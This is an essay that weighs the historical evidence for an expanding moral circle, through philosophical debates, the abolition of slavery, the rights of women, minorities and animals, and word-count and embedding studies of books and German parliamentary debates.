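# Historical evidence that moral concern has widened, from Pinker to Buchanan and Powell

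## What it means to say that the moral circle has expanded

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society considers important for their own sake. Many historians, philosophers and psychologists hold that this set has grown over the centuries. They usually point to the abolition of slavery, the rights that women and minorities have won, and laws against cruelty to animals. However, writers have meant different things by the claim, and good evidence for one version can provide almost no support for another.

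### From Lecky to Buchanan and Powell

The image goes back to the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky's *History of European Morals* (1869). Lecky was defending the view that people grasp basic moral truths by intuition against the objection that past ages had approved of infanticide, gladiatorial shows and slavery. He answered that the direction of moral change stays constant even though moral standards vary. In his account, benevolence extends first to the family, then to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity and finally the animals. Lecky admitted that generalisations about moral history could be only approximately true.

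The philosopher Peter Singer used Lecky's sentence as an epigraph for *The Expanding Circle* (1981) and proposed that reasoning drives the expansion. Anyone who defends their conduct to their own group has to treat their own interests as no more important than those of other members. They can then ask why the group's members should matter more than outsiders, if the only answer is that the group is theirs. Plato went only part of the way, urging Greeks at war not to enslave other Greeks or raze their houses, but accepting that they could do both to non-Greeks. Singer thought the circle should expand to include all sentient beings, meaning those that can feel pleasure or pain.

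Thirty years later, the psychologist Steven Pinker assembled the best-known historical case in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), a book about violence. In a talk from the same year, *A History of Violence*, he described declines in genocide, war, torture and slavery, and in the mistreatment of minorities, women, children and animals. In *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, he explains that he uses "violence" in its dictionary sense of physical force meant to injure, and he includes violence by institutions, such as capital punishment and deliberate famine. A decline in violence overlaps only partly with an expansion of the moral circle. A state can stop killing a minority and still bar its members from voting, and murders can become rarer without anyone caring about more people.

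The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell address inclusion directly in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They call a morality inclusivist if it gives standing to all human beings, and to some animals, whatever group they belong to and whether or not they can help or harm us. They take it as well established that such moralities have spread, and want to explain how a species with our evolutionary history could have produced them and what can undo them. The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out in a review that making the case for progress is not the book's chief aim, and that Buchanan and Powell deny any uniform tendency towards inclusion. Evidence that the expansion happened therefore has to come mostly from other sources.

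### Belief, law and treatment

A society can widen its moral circle in its members' beliefs, in its laws, or in how people treat one another, and these changes can happen at different times. The essayist Gwern Branwen remarks in *The Narrowing Circle* (2019) that Thomas Jefferson surely saw that slavery was on its way out, yet Jefferson kept his slaves. In 1981 Singer thought that equal concern for all humanity was only beginning to be accepted in moral argument and was far from accepted in practice.

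Laws can change before conduct does, too. Imperial Rome seems to have banned infanticide eventually, but the Christian writer Tertullian, whom Branwen quotes, complained that people broke this law with more impunity than any other. Legal gains can also be reversed for a time. Revolutionary France let foreigners inherit property in 1790, in the name of human brotherhood. Singer recounts that within a few years the Napoleonic code limited this right to foreigners whose own countries offered the same to the French, a restriction that lasted until 1819.

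Treatment may improve without any change in beliefs. The United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades. Branwen doubts that Americans have become more merciful, and argues instead that no modern traitor could open the country to invasion, so the old punishment no longer serves its purpose.

### Standing and weight

A being has moral standing if it counts morally at all, however little. Its moral weight is how much its interests count compared with the similar interests of others. The philosopher Rafael Ruiz, summarising the paper *Beyond the Expanding Circle* (2026), calls these the width and the depth of the circle and objects that the usual picture conflates them. On Singer's view, which is shaped like a cylinder, a mouse's pain matters as much as a similar human pain, although humans also have interests, in education for instance, that mice lack. Most people's view is closer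 to a cone, which can include exactly the same beings, but with weight decreasing from oneself and one's family to strangers and animals.

Ruiz argues that people rarely treated women as having no moral standing at all, as they would a rock. A man who would not let his wife vote could still think it wrong to kill her. Reform therefore mostly gave more weight to people who were already inside the moral circle. That seems right, and it makes it hard to measure the circle by listing the groups within it, since the list would be the same before and after women won the vote.

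Buchanan and Powell had already made much the same distinction. They describe inclusion as both more beings gaining moral standing and more beings gaining the highest moral status. In their account, a higher status gives a being's interests more weight or gives it additional rights. Ruiz's criticism applies more to the metaphor of the expanding circle than to their book.

Slavery in the early United States illustrates the distinction. *The Federalist 54* (1788), almost certainly written by James Madison under the pen name Publius, discusses whether slaves should count towards a state's seats in Congress. An imagined southerner argues that the law let a master sell, confine and beat a slave at will, but also protected the slave's life and limbs against everyone, including the master, and punished the slave for violence against others. He concludes that the law regarded the slave "as a moral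 person, not as a mere article of property".

If a law forbids owners to kill their slaves, the slave's interest in staying alive counts, at least on paper. It apparently counts for his own sake, since a law that protected only the owner's investment would hardly need to restrain the owner. The slave therefore already has moral standing, even though his interest in living with his family, or in not being whipped, counts for almost nothing against the master's convenience. If the state then forbids the sale of human beings, it gives more weight to interests to which the law had given almost no weight, but nobody new enters the circle.

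All of this concerns the text of the law, and Madison's southerner had a motive for reading it generously, because he wanted more seats for the South. Publius conceded that the reasoning was "a little strained in some points". The three-fifths rule he was defending fixed how many representatives a state would get and did not measure the moral weight of slaves. Slaves had no vote, so a higher fraction would have given more power to their masters.

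Some people were outside the moral circle, or close to it. Singer writes that many early English settlers in Australia regarded Aboriginal people as a kind of pest, to be hunted when they caused trouble. This may even be a case of what Ruiz calls negative weight, where people regard a being's destruction as good, as they have with plagues of insects and enemy soldiers.

### When a change for the better is moral progress

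The claim that the moral circle has expanded is descriptive, and calling the expansion progress adds the judgment that it was good. For Buchanan and Powell, moral progress in what they call the robust sense must also come about, at least in significant part, through people's moral powers, or else improve those powers. These powers are the capacities to hold moral concepts, to make and follow moral arguments, to care about consistency and to act from moral motives. Buchanan and Powell also accept a looser sense, in which self-interested human action can produce moral progress. They reject the loosest sense, in which any welcome change counts, because a natural event that wiped out a deadly parasite would then be moral progress.

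Murder is their test case. Homicide rates in Europe have fallen about fiftyfold over five and a half centuries. If the sociologist Norbert Elias and Pinker are right, the main causes were states that suppressed private violence and markets that rewarded peaceful dealings with strangers. Murders in a town might halve, for example, because the king sent constables and people feared being hanged, even though their beliefs about whose death matters had not changed. Fewer deaths would be morally better, but the improvement would not have come from anyone's moral powers, and the killing might well resume if the constables left.

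A few pages later, Buchanan and Powell count the fall in homicide as moral progress after all. They say that many people now seem to have internalised a norm against killing that is broader than before because it covers strangers. This is compatible with their earlier judgment if the two apply to different centuries, but a falling homicide rate doesn't show which applies when. Sauer, Blunden and colleagues' survey *Moral progress* (2021) treats the decline as progress only on a broad conception that includes any morally desirable change.

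A law can also give legal status to more people without showing that moral concern has widened. In 212 CE the emperor Caracalla extended citizenship to all free adult men in Roman territory. Some historians suspect that he wanted taxes, recruits or quieter provinces. If they are right, many people became citizens without anyone caring more about them. Buchanan and Powell contrast a strategic conception of morality, in which a being's status depends on its power to help or harm us, with a subject-centred one, in which status depends on what the being is like. A people that accepts its neighbours because their army is useful is acting on the strategic conception, and may exclude them once the army is gone.

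Buchanan and Powell's typology has ten kinds of moral progress, and inclusion is only part of it. People can comply better with norms they already accept. They can acquire a concept they lacked, such as sexual harassment, which lets victims name the wrong done to them. They can come to condemn what they once allowed, as with duelling and foot-binding. They can also stop condemning harmless acts, which Buchanan and Powell call proper demoralization. Their examples are lending at interest, premarital sex, same-sex relations and interracial marriage.

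These kinds overlap. A country that repeals its laws against gay sex has dropped a needless prohibition and has probably also given more weight to gay people's interests, so a historian could classify the reform as either kind. Ruiz warns against solving this by counting every moral improvement as an expansion of the circle. "The circle has expanded" would then mean only that things had become morally better.

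### The beings put out of the circle

Branwen objects to the history itself because people who tell it overlook the beings that have lost moral standing. Greeks and Romans gave their gods property and food, and consulted them on affairs of state. The dead had claims as well. William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379 largely to have prayers said for his soul in its chapel, which he staffed with ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers. By the time Richard Dawkins, a biologist and fellow of the college, described the arrangement, only one chaplain and two prayers a year remained.

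Branwen wonders whether the "expanding circle" would be better called a "shifting circle", because some beings have lost moral standing. Snakes and other animals once held sacred are now seen as ordinary animals. The status of fetuses and newborns has changed repeatedly. Rome's Twelve Tables ordered fathers to kill deformed infants, later law seems to have forbidden infanticide, and abortion has been a crime in some periods and permitted in others. Branwen also includes prisoners, citing a US Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people were sexually abused in detention in 2008. Branwen charges that believers in the expanding circle assume their conclusion, since they count every inclusion as progress but dismiss exclusions by saying that the excluded being never existed or never mattered.

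Branwen quotes C. S. Lewis for a fairly good reason not to count the loss of the gods as a contraction of the moral circle. People stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them, so their view of the facts changed, not their morals. Similarly, someone who stops sacrificing to Apollo after concluding that he doesn't exist has not become callous. But if the loss of the gods is not a contraction, then some celebrated expansions are not moral changes either. A person who starts caring about fish after learning that they feel pain has also changed their view of the facts.

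The more general reply is that dropping concern for things without interests is no loss and may be an improvement. Singer gave an early version in 1981, arguing that if we imagine ourselves in the position of a tree or a mountain, we find a perfect blank, so there is nothing to take into account. Buchanan and Powell go further, saying that shrinking the circle can be moral progress, at least where giving moral standing to a sacred object places unacceptable burdens on beings who do warrant concern. They grant that wrongly excluding a being will often do more harm than wrongly including one.

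This reply works, but it means the thesis can no longer be a count of beings admitted, because some admissions are now errors and some expulsions are gains. The thesis becomes the claim that the circle has moved closer to the one we ought to have, which depends on a judgment about who deserves concern that historical records cannot provide. Two people can therefore agree on every date and statute and still disagree about the trend. Someone who believes a fetus has the standing of a child will see an enormous contraction in the millions of abortions performed each year, while someone who thinks an early fetus has no interests will see none.

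The reply also does not apply to all of Branwen's cases, because prisoners and farm animals do have interests. But Branwen mostly describes the present abuse of prisoners and gives no comparable figure for earlier centuries. This is evidence of a gap in the moral circle, but not that the circle has shrunk.

### Evidence for and against

Defenders of the thesis can rely less on disputed value judgments by confining it to humans after birth and animals that can plainly suffer, whose interests hardly anyone disputes. Buchanan and Powell similarly keep to examples that are uncontroversial within a broadly liberal outlook. Critics cited by Sauer and colleagues object that starting from agreed examples takes the status quo and Eurocentric assumptions for granted. The narrower claim still includes a value judgment, but defenders can state it openly and test the rest against historical evidence.

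The best evidence that the moral circle has expanded would be a case where belief, law and treatment all changed in the same direction for the same beings, and where people gave moral reasons for the change while making sacrifices for it. Buchanan and Powell note that abolitionists made moral appeals against strong self-interested opposition, which is much better evidence of wider concern than a reform that benefited the people who made it. The evidence would be stronger still if the new treatment continued after the incentives that first encouraged it disappeared.

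Evidence against the thesis would include any group with undisputed interests that lost standing or weight, any law that left conduct unchanged, and any improvement that policing, profit or a corrected factual belief fully explains. A setback in one country does not refute a gain in another, because these are local judgments and there is no agreed way to combine them into a global one. To meet Branwen's complaint about selection, a fair test has to choose its groups before looking at how each fared, and it has to include prisoners and farm animals as well as women and slaves.

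## Laws and practices concerning slavery, women, minorities and animals

In *The Better Angels of our Nature*, Pinker groups this history into two periods. What he calls the humanitarian revolution took off around the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, with the first organised movements against slavery, judicial torture, duelling and sadistic punishment. The rights revolutions began in the late 1950s and concerned violence against ethnic minorities, women, children, gay people and animals. He documents both periods with time series, and most of those on rights end between 1994 and 2010.

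England had 222 capital offences in the eighteenth century, including poaching and keeping company with gypsies, but only four by 1861. Pinker notes that many European countries stopped executing people well before they repealed the death penalty, so conduct there improved ahead of the law. The United States was executing about fifty people a year when he spoke in 2011, against some 16,500 homicides. Executions then fell for several years but were close to fifty again in 2025. Pinker concedes that many American prison practices are unjust but argues that they do not compare with the lethal sadism of earlier punishments. That is surely true of how the state treats each convict, but the comparison leaves out how many people are imprisoned.

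### The abolition of slavery

Slavery was an ordinary institution in 1787, when twelve men met in a London print shop to form a committee against it. The writer Adam Hochschild, quoted in a review in Revolutionary History, estimates that well over three-quarters of all people alive at the end of the eighteenth century lived in some kind of bondage, including serfdom.

Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807. In 1833 it passed an act to free more than 800,000 slaves in the colonies, though most had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. France abolished slavery in 1794, restored it under Napoleon in 1802 and abolished it for good in 1848. The United States followed in 1865 and Brazil in 1888. The last countries on Pinker's list are Saudi Arabia, in 1962, and Mauritania, in 1980. Mauritania's government announced abolition that year and decreed it in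 1981, but did not make slaveholding a crime until 2007.

In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape describe how the British campaign drew its core support from Protestant Dissenters, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists. The three largest Dissenting groups made up only about 3.5 per cent of adults in 1807 and 6 per cent by the mid-1830s. Dissenters won because the main parties needed them. In 1807 the Tory elite hoped that ending the slave trade would repair its damaged legitimacy, and in 1832 Dissenters supplied the Whigs' margin of victory and could demand emancipation in return. The acts are therefore stronger evidence of a determined minority's influence on Parliament than of widening concern among Britons in general.

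Hirsch (2020), in *The myth of Britain's 'clean break' with slavery*, objects to accounts in which a benevolent government granted freedom, and credits black campaigners with leading the fight for the 1833 act. Enslaved people also freed themselves. The revolt that began in the French colony of Saint-Domingue in 1791 led to the founding of Haiti in 1804. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, writes that the revolt at first set back abolition in Britain, because it frightened Parliament and helped persuade William Wilberforce, the movement's leader in Parliament, to pause his campaign. Renewed war with France then made Britain a de facto ally of Haiti. In the winter of 1831–32 tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans rebelled, and the planters' reprisals shocked the British public shortly before Parliament voted for emancipation.

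Slave revolts are ambiguous evidence that moral concern has widened. Parliament probably freed the slaves partly because it feared another Saint-Domingue, which fits what Buchanan and Powell call the strategic conception of morality. But the reprisals probably also moved the public to pity, which is evidence of wider moral concern.

### What abolition cost Britain

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that suppressing the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that Britain lost some 5,000 lives in the effort, most of them to disease. For comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23 per cent of national product between 1975 and 1996.

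Very little of this was government spending. Ships, diplomats and courts took 0.05 per cent of national income a year, and compensation to slave owners took 0.09. The largest items were income that Britain gave up: 0.55 per cent from the slave trade and its supplies, and 0.54 per cent from lower exports to the West Indies. Consumers also paid more for sugar. (The listed items in fact add up to 1.95 per cent. They match the stated total of 1.78 only without the 0.17 for reduced exports to West Africa, which perhaps overlaps with the lost sales to slave traders.)

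The compensation was £20 million, about 5 per cent of GDP at the time, and went entirely to the owners. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) defends it as the only practical and peaceful way to end slavery. The payment shows that taxpayers would bear a heavy cost for abolition, since contemporaries expected it to raise taxes by 4 per cent for ten years. It also shows that Parliament still recognised the owners' claim to have lost property, but no claim by the people whose labour they had taken.

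The same article reports new archival work by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan on the navy's patrols. The patrols occupied over 14 per cent of the fleet at their peak, around 1850. They captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but slavers shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic per decade from 1811 to 1850. The trade's big fall came after Brazil banned it in 1850, five years after Parliament had authorised the navy to seize Brazilian slave ships. Kaufmann and Pape attribute the Brazilian and Cuban bans to British coercion, and so credit Britain with ending about 80 per cent of the trade, even though the patrols alone achieved fairly little.

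### Economic interest and moral motive

Most of that 1.8 per cent is forgone income, so the estimate depends on how British slavery would have fared without abolition. The Trinidadian historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up the slave trade because its West Indian colonies had become less profitable, which would mean it sacrificed little. Drescher argued in *Econocide* (1977) that British slavery was at the height of its potential, and that a mobilised public forced the government to damage the country's economy.

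The figures support Drescher. British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. In the thirty-five years after the ban, British West Indian sugar output fell by nearly a quarter while output in competing slave economies more than tripled. The long decline came after abolition, probably because British planters could no longer buy slaves while their competitors still could.

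Williams still has defenders. In a 2012 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Barbara Solow cited research by David Beck Ryden showing that by 1807 London warehouses were full of sugar that high-cost West Indian planters could not sell abroad. The historian David Brion Davis answered that Ryden limits the decline to a few years before 1807 and does not think slavery was inefficient. He added Drescher's objection that Ryden often ignores the effect of the Napoleonic war on exports, and that in 1806–07 Britain supplied a larger share of the Atlantic market in sugar and coffee than ever before. Davis has the stronger argument, because a glut of a few years might lead a government to restrict planting temporarily but is a poor reason to end a trade permanently.

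Another article in The New York Review of Books points out that Drescher and his followers have not explained why so many people at the time believed that the West Indies were in decline. A member of Parliament who wrongly thought the colonies were finished was not knowingly giving up much. Kaufmann and Pape reply, in effect, that people did know what abolition would cost. Its opponents publicised the cost energetically, and in 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade while saying that they expected to lose exports to Africa.

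Refuting Williams rules out only one selfish motive. Blackburn argues that Westminster expected the US Congress to end slave imports in 1808 and did not want the Americans to gain moral capital from it. Kaufmann and Pape think the Dissenters cared most about England. The Dissenters saw slavery as part of the same corruption as the aristocracy and the established Church, and believed God would punish the nation for it. Most Britons had long thought slavery wrong because it violated everyone's right to liberty, but hardly anyone acted on that belief before the 1780s. The historian interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* also stresses the gap between holding a value and feeling compelled to act on it.

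If this is right, the abolition campaign changed what people were prepared to do about slaves more than whether they thought slaves mattered. Abolition is still the best single example of a state making a costly moral commitment. Gwee and Tan found that ideology was the main factor in how members of Parliament voted on proposals to end the patrols, when the expense was already clear. But the commitment had limits, as Parliament showed in 1846 when it equalised the duties on sugar, which let slave-grown sugar compete with sugar from the colonies where Britain had freed the slaves.

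### Forced labour today

Slavery is now illegal everywhere, but an estimated 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021, according to ILO, Walk Free and IOM's *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022). That was 3.5 per thousand people in the world, compared with an estimated 3.4 per thousand in 2016. Walk Free's *Global findings* still used the 2021 estimates in late 2026.

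The number of people in forced labour is more than twice the number of Africans whom slavers shipped across the Atlantic in three and a half centuries. Their share of the population, about a third of one per cent, is far smaller than Hochschild's three-quarters. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the figures cover different conditions. Forced labour here means work that people have not volunteered for and do under threat of a penalty, most commonly the withholding of wages. Few of these people are legally owned or will pass their condition on to their children. Hochschild's figure includes serfs, many of whom lived very differently from slaves on a sugar plantation.

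Pinker compares eras by a person's chance of becoming a victim rather than by the total number of victims. He points out that, judged by totals alone, every birth makes the world worse, because any child might come to harm. He also distinguishes a clandestine, universally condemned crime from an institution that everybody accepted. This distinction holds for most forced labour today, but states impose 14 per cent of it, affecting 3.9 million people. Over half of those cases involve abuses of compulsory prison labour, which is neither clandestine nor universally condemned.

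### Women and minorities

New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, and Switzerland did so in federal elections only in 1971. Legal equality within marriage often took longer. In England, with narrow exceptions, a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife until the House of Lords ended the exemption in 1991. In a grave recent reversal, the Taliban have barred girls in Afghanistan from secondary school since retaking power in 2021.

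Pinker's figures for women concern violence. He reports that rape in the United States has fallen by 80 per cent since the early 1970s and that domestic violence against women has fallen by two-thirds. Fewer husbands now kill their wives, but the number of wives who kill their husbands has fallen much more steeply. The steeper fall is more likely to have happened because more women can now leave a violent marriage than because concern for husbands has grown.

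For racial minorities, Pinker cites the end of lynching in the United States, which once killed about 150 people a year, and a fall in the number of countries whose laws discriminate against ethnic minorities. In 1964 Congress outlawed segregation in public places and discrimination in employment. Pinker also counts the spread of affirmative action as part of the trend, and by 2003 more countries favoured disadvantaged minorities than discriminated against them. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ended most race-conscious university admissions. Whether that ruling counts as a gain or a loss depends on whether one agrees with its supporters, who saw it as equal treatment, or its opponents, who saw it as a retreat from equality.

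Laws on homosexuality are easier to score. England and Wales partly decriminalised sex between men in 1967, and India's Supreme Court struck down the country's colonial-era ban in 2018. About a third of UN members still have such bans, and Uganda added the death penalty for some offences in 2023. Pinker's graphs for homosexuality and slavery both show the cumulative number of states that have changed their laws. That number can't fall unless its compiler removes states that reverse the change, so a smooth rising curve is partly a product of the method.

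### Animals

In 1822 Parliament passed an act, sponsored by the Irish member Richard Martin, that let magistrates fine people for cruelly beating or ill-treating horses, cattle and sheep. Later laws go much further. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 covers all vertebrates as well as octopuses, crabs and their relatives. It set up a committee to report on whether ministers have properly considered animals' welfare when making policy, but it does not oblige ministers to decide in the animals' favour. The European Union has banned barren battery cages for laying hens since 2012, though farmers may still use larger cages with perches and nests.

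Over roughly the same period, the number of land animals slaughtered for food each year rose from about eight billion in 1961 to more than eighty billion by the early 2020s, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Most were chickens. The human population grew by a factor of about 2.6, so the number of animals killed per person roughly quadrupled. Fish farms probably kill about as many animals again, but the number is uncertain because governments record fish by weight.

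Protection and harm can rise together because welfare laws regulate how farmers treat each animal and set no limit on how many they keep. Suppose a law halves the suffering of each chicken while the number of chickens grows tenfold. The total is then five times what it was. Cruelty laws also tend to forbid only unnecessary suffering, and courts and officials have generally accepted standard farming methods as necessary. People who grow richer buy more meat, and when they switch from beef to chicken they need far more animals for the same weight, because one steer yields as much meat as a couple of hundred chickens. None of this requires anyone to care less about animals than their grandparents did. (Someone who thinks that most farmed animals have lives worth living would dispute that the total is harm at all.)

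Pinker's three graphs on animals track American households with hunters, films in which animals were harmed, and vegetarianism. He discusses factory-farmed chickens in the same part of the book, but none of these graphs covers them. Pinker prefers shares to totals, and even by that measure the treatment of chickens, the most numerous farmed birds, has got worse. A chicken's chance of spending its life in a crowded shed was close to zero in 1900 and is well over half today.

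### Objections to Pinker's selection

Historians have criticized Pinker's choice of evidence, most fully in *The Darker Angels of Our Nature* (2021), a collection edited by Philip Dwyer and Mark Micale. Its contributors argue that he relies on doubtful figures for earlier centuries and gives too little weight to colonial violence. The journalist Elizabeth Kolbert had made a similar complaint in *The New Yorker*, questioning how humanitarian Britain was when it was giving up drawing and quartering but still shipping slaves across the Atlantic.

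Pinker replies that his list of history's worst atrocities includes the Atlantic slave trade, the destruction of the American Indians, British India and the Congo Free State, and that the book discusses colonial conquest and its crimes in more than 25 places. He also says that he avoided data from advocacy groups and plotted each data set in full so that he could not choose convenient start and end dates. He says that he addresses Kolbert's question directly in the book, where he asks how people can compartmentalise their moral sense, allowing liberal democracies to practise slavery and colonial oppression.

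This answers the charge that Pinker ignored colonialism, but it doesn't settle whether his series are representative. Plotting a whole data set doesn't prevent bias if nobody collected data on the people who fared worst. European courts kept records of executions for centuries, while Pinker says that no one has any idea how many people died in the African slave raids of the nineteenth century. And if moral concern is as compartmentalised as he says, the fall in England's number of capital offences is evidence of how the state treated its subjects at home, but not of how it treated people in its colonies.

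The series on slavery has a similar gap. Davis notes that Drescher's later history of abolition continues into the twentieth century, when massive systems of coerced labour returned. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union forced millions of people to work in camps, but neither state formally re-legalised slavery, so a graph of legal bans keeps rising through the 1930s and 1940s and does not show this forced labour. Pinker discusses these regimes at length in his chapters on war and genocide.

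## What books, parliamentary debates and surveys show

A state can change its laws while most of its people keep their old opinions, so books, speeches and polls are more direct evidence of opinion than laws are. Google has scanned millions of books published since 1800, and two studies of that collection reached opposite conclusions about whether moral concern has widened.

### How closely books link concern to people, animals and nature

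In *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment*, Leach, Kitchin and Sutton (2023) chose 84 words, fourteen each for family ("sister"), the in-group ("colleague"), marginalised people ("pauper", "disabled", "Jew"), outgroups ("foreigner", "rival"), animals ("dog") and the environment ("river"). For each decade from the 1830s to the 1990s, they measured how much closer each word was to words of concern than to words of indifference.

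The measure relies on word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a computer assigns to a word, and it can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The arrows start out pointing in random directions. A program then repeatedly predicts which words in the text occur near each other and adjusts the arrows slightly to reduce its errors. Words that appear near similar words, such as "cup" and "saucer", end up with arrows pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures their similarity, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. Leach and colleagues used embeddings that other researchers had built separately for each decade of Google Books.

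To score the word "son" in a given decade, they took its average cosine with 18 words of concern, such as "care", "compassion" and "help", and subtracted its average cosine with 11 words of indifference, such as "apathy" and "neglect". They then divided the result by the standard deviation of that decade's differences to put all decades on a common scale. If the two averages are 0.25 and 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.10, the score is (0.25 − 0.10) / 0.10 = 1.5.

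Words for family averaged 1.48, those for animals 0.62, for marginalised people 0.29 and for outgroups −0.49. These scores look sensible, since people rank the groups in roughly the same order when psychologists ask them.

Scores rose over time across all 84 words taken together, with a slope of 0.12. This is probably a standardised slope, in which case the average word gained roughly 0.4 points over the whole period. By comparison, family words and outgroup words are about two points apart. Leach and colleagues call the trends "quite modest". The upward trend remained when they allowed for books becoming more positive in general.

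Scores for words about marginalised people rose faster than scores for words about family and the in-group, by 0.25, although the uncertainty range extends almost to zero (0.02 to 0.47). By the end of the period, the language used in books about marginalised people was much like the language used about the in-group. The idea of an expanding circle predicts this pattern, since people near the edge should gain most. But when Leach and colleagues ignored the groups and compared the lowest-scoring words with the highest-scoring ones, they found no difference in how fast the scores had risen. Their results therefore support a general rise in the language of concern, with extra gains for one group near the edge of the circle.

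### How often books use moral words

The economist Jetter (2024), in *On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism*, counted moral words in about 15 million books published between 1800 and 2000. (A table in the appendix gives totals that add up to only 5.3 million.) He covered six languages, counting American and British English separately, and used word lists based on a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for studying moral language. Morally universal words concern care and fairness, such as "compassion", "harm", "justice" and "rights". Communal words concern loyalty and authority, such as "nation", "family", "duty" and "obey". For each language and year, Jetter calculated

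net universalism = share of universal words − share of communal words.

In American books of 1800–1809, universal words made up 0.39 per cent of all words and communal words 0.65 per cent, so the net figure (universal minus communal) was −0.26 percentage points. In the 1990s the shares were 0.33 and 0.72 per cent, and the net figure was −0.39. Slightly more than half of this 0.13-point fall came from the rise in communal words. That rise need not mean that people cared less about outsiders, because writers can mention families and communities more often without excluding anyone.

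Net universalism fell in all six languages, by two to three standard deviations. Universal words became rarer in every language, while communal words became more common in French, Spanish, American English and British English. Net universalism rose again in the second half of the twentieth century in French, Italian and both forms of English. Jetter suggests that this rise may explain why so many recent writers believe the moral circle is expanding, since it happened in their lifetimes.

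In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, Jetter (2026) reports the same decline in Chinese, Russian and Hebrew books. The working paper had left these languages out because Google has few early books in them, with only 248 in Chinese, 722 in Russian and 84 in Hebrew for 1800–1819. A trend that starts from so few books only weakly supports the general claim.

### Words of reasoning and religion

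Singer and Pinker both hold that reasoning widens moral concern. To test this, Jetter counted causal words, such as "because", and checked whether moral words became more common in the same years. He controlled for anything that affected all the languages in a given year, such as a world war. Universal moral words became more common along with causal words, but so did communal ones, and Jetter reports that the communal link was stronger. He concludes that reason may promote both kinds of morality, which would fit a period that saw both the end of slavery and the Holocaust.

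This result is shaky. In the working paper, at least seven words, including "control", "obey" and "permit", are on both the causal list and the communal list, so an author who writes "control" raises both counts. The coefficients are also inconsistent. Jetter reports that causal words are linked to universal words with a coefficient of 0.614 and to communal words with one of 0.611. Net universalism is one share minus the other, so its coefficient should be close to zero, but Jetter reports −0.582. The abstract of the published article still describes the communal link as stronger. The word "because" is also a poor sign of good reasoning, since propagandists can use it as often as philosophers.

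By contrast, when religious words became more common, communal words became slightly rarer and universal words hardly changed. In American books, religious words fell from about one word in 100 in the early 1800s to one in 435 in the 1990s. Jetter presents all of these findings as correlations.

### Why both studies can be right

Leach and colleagues measured what concern is attached to, while Jetter measured how often moral words occur. Suppose that a million words of text from 1830 contained 1,000 mentions of care, 50 of them about paupers, and that the same amount of text from 1990 contained 600, with 120 about paupers. Jetter's count would fall, but the score for "pauper" in Leach and colleagues' study would probably rise, because the word would be more closely associated with "care".

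Neither method measures the moral circle directly. A planter's manual on the care of slaves would bring "slave" closer to "care". "Concern" can mean worry, and "concerning" usually means "about". A word can also move towards moral language because writers are hostile to the people it names. Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, used embeddings from the same Google collection and found that "Jew" was among the ten words that moved fastest towards moral relevance, and that the moral category most relevant to it was degradation.

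Jetter's lists have worse problems. They include vices as well as virtues, so "war" is the most frequent universal word in English, and a book celebrating a conquest can score as highly universalist. They also don't account for whom a word applies to. A demand for equal rights for white men contains two universal words. By Jetter's own figures, universal words make up 0.26 per cent of the New Testament, less than the average for American books. "Love" is not on the universal list, and "enemy" is on the communal one, so an instruction to love one's enemy would count against universalism. The communal list also contains "group", "class", "position" and "control", which writers on science and administration constantly use without moral meaning.

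The mix of books has changed too, with many more scientific works in the twentieth century. Jetter therefore repeated his count on fiction alone, and on a sample with at most 6,000 books per year, and found a long decline in both. Leach and colleagues found the same rise in fiction and in a collection of American texts balanced by genre, although they could test only 38 of their words there. So the growth of scientific publishing can't fully explain either trend. But novels and their authors have changed as well. As more women and members of minorities published books, the language about these groups could have become more sympathetic without any older author changing their views. Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, also warn that editorial policy affects what appears in print.

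Vocabulary also changes. Jetter's universal list lacks "charity", "mercy" and "benevolence", which probably makes early books look less universal than they were. Adding these words would therefore make the decline steeper, but adding "racism", which is also missing, would make it less steep. Nobody can say in advance which effect would be larger.

Embeddings track some moral changes that historians have documented in other ways. Xie and colleagues found that "slavery" stood on the border between virtue and vice in the early 1800s and moved towards the centre of vice over the next two centuries, with a drop around the time of the American Civil War. This is good evidence that published opinion turned against slavery, but much weaker evidence about how writers regarded enslaved people.

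### German parliamentary debates on migration

A person reading a speech in context can tell whether the speaker wants to help a group or keep it out, which a word count cannot show. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 63,000 passages mentioning migrants, from debates between 1867 and 2025. Student assistants labelled 2,184 of them by hand. They classed a passage as solidarity if the speaker was willing to share resources with migrants, as anti-solidarity if the speaker wanted to restrict or exclude them, and otherwise as mixed or neither.

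Large language models then labelled the whole collection, and the researchers used the hand-labelled passages to estimate and correct the models' systematic errors. For example, the models chose "neither" too often, especially when a speaker in an old debate expressed support through legal argument rather than openly emotional language. Correcting for this raised the estimated shares of both solidarity and anti-solidarity.

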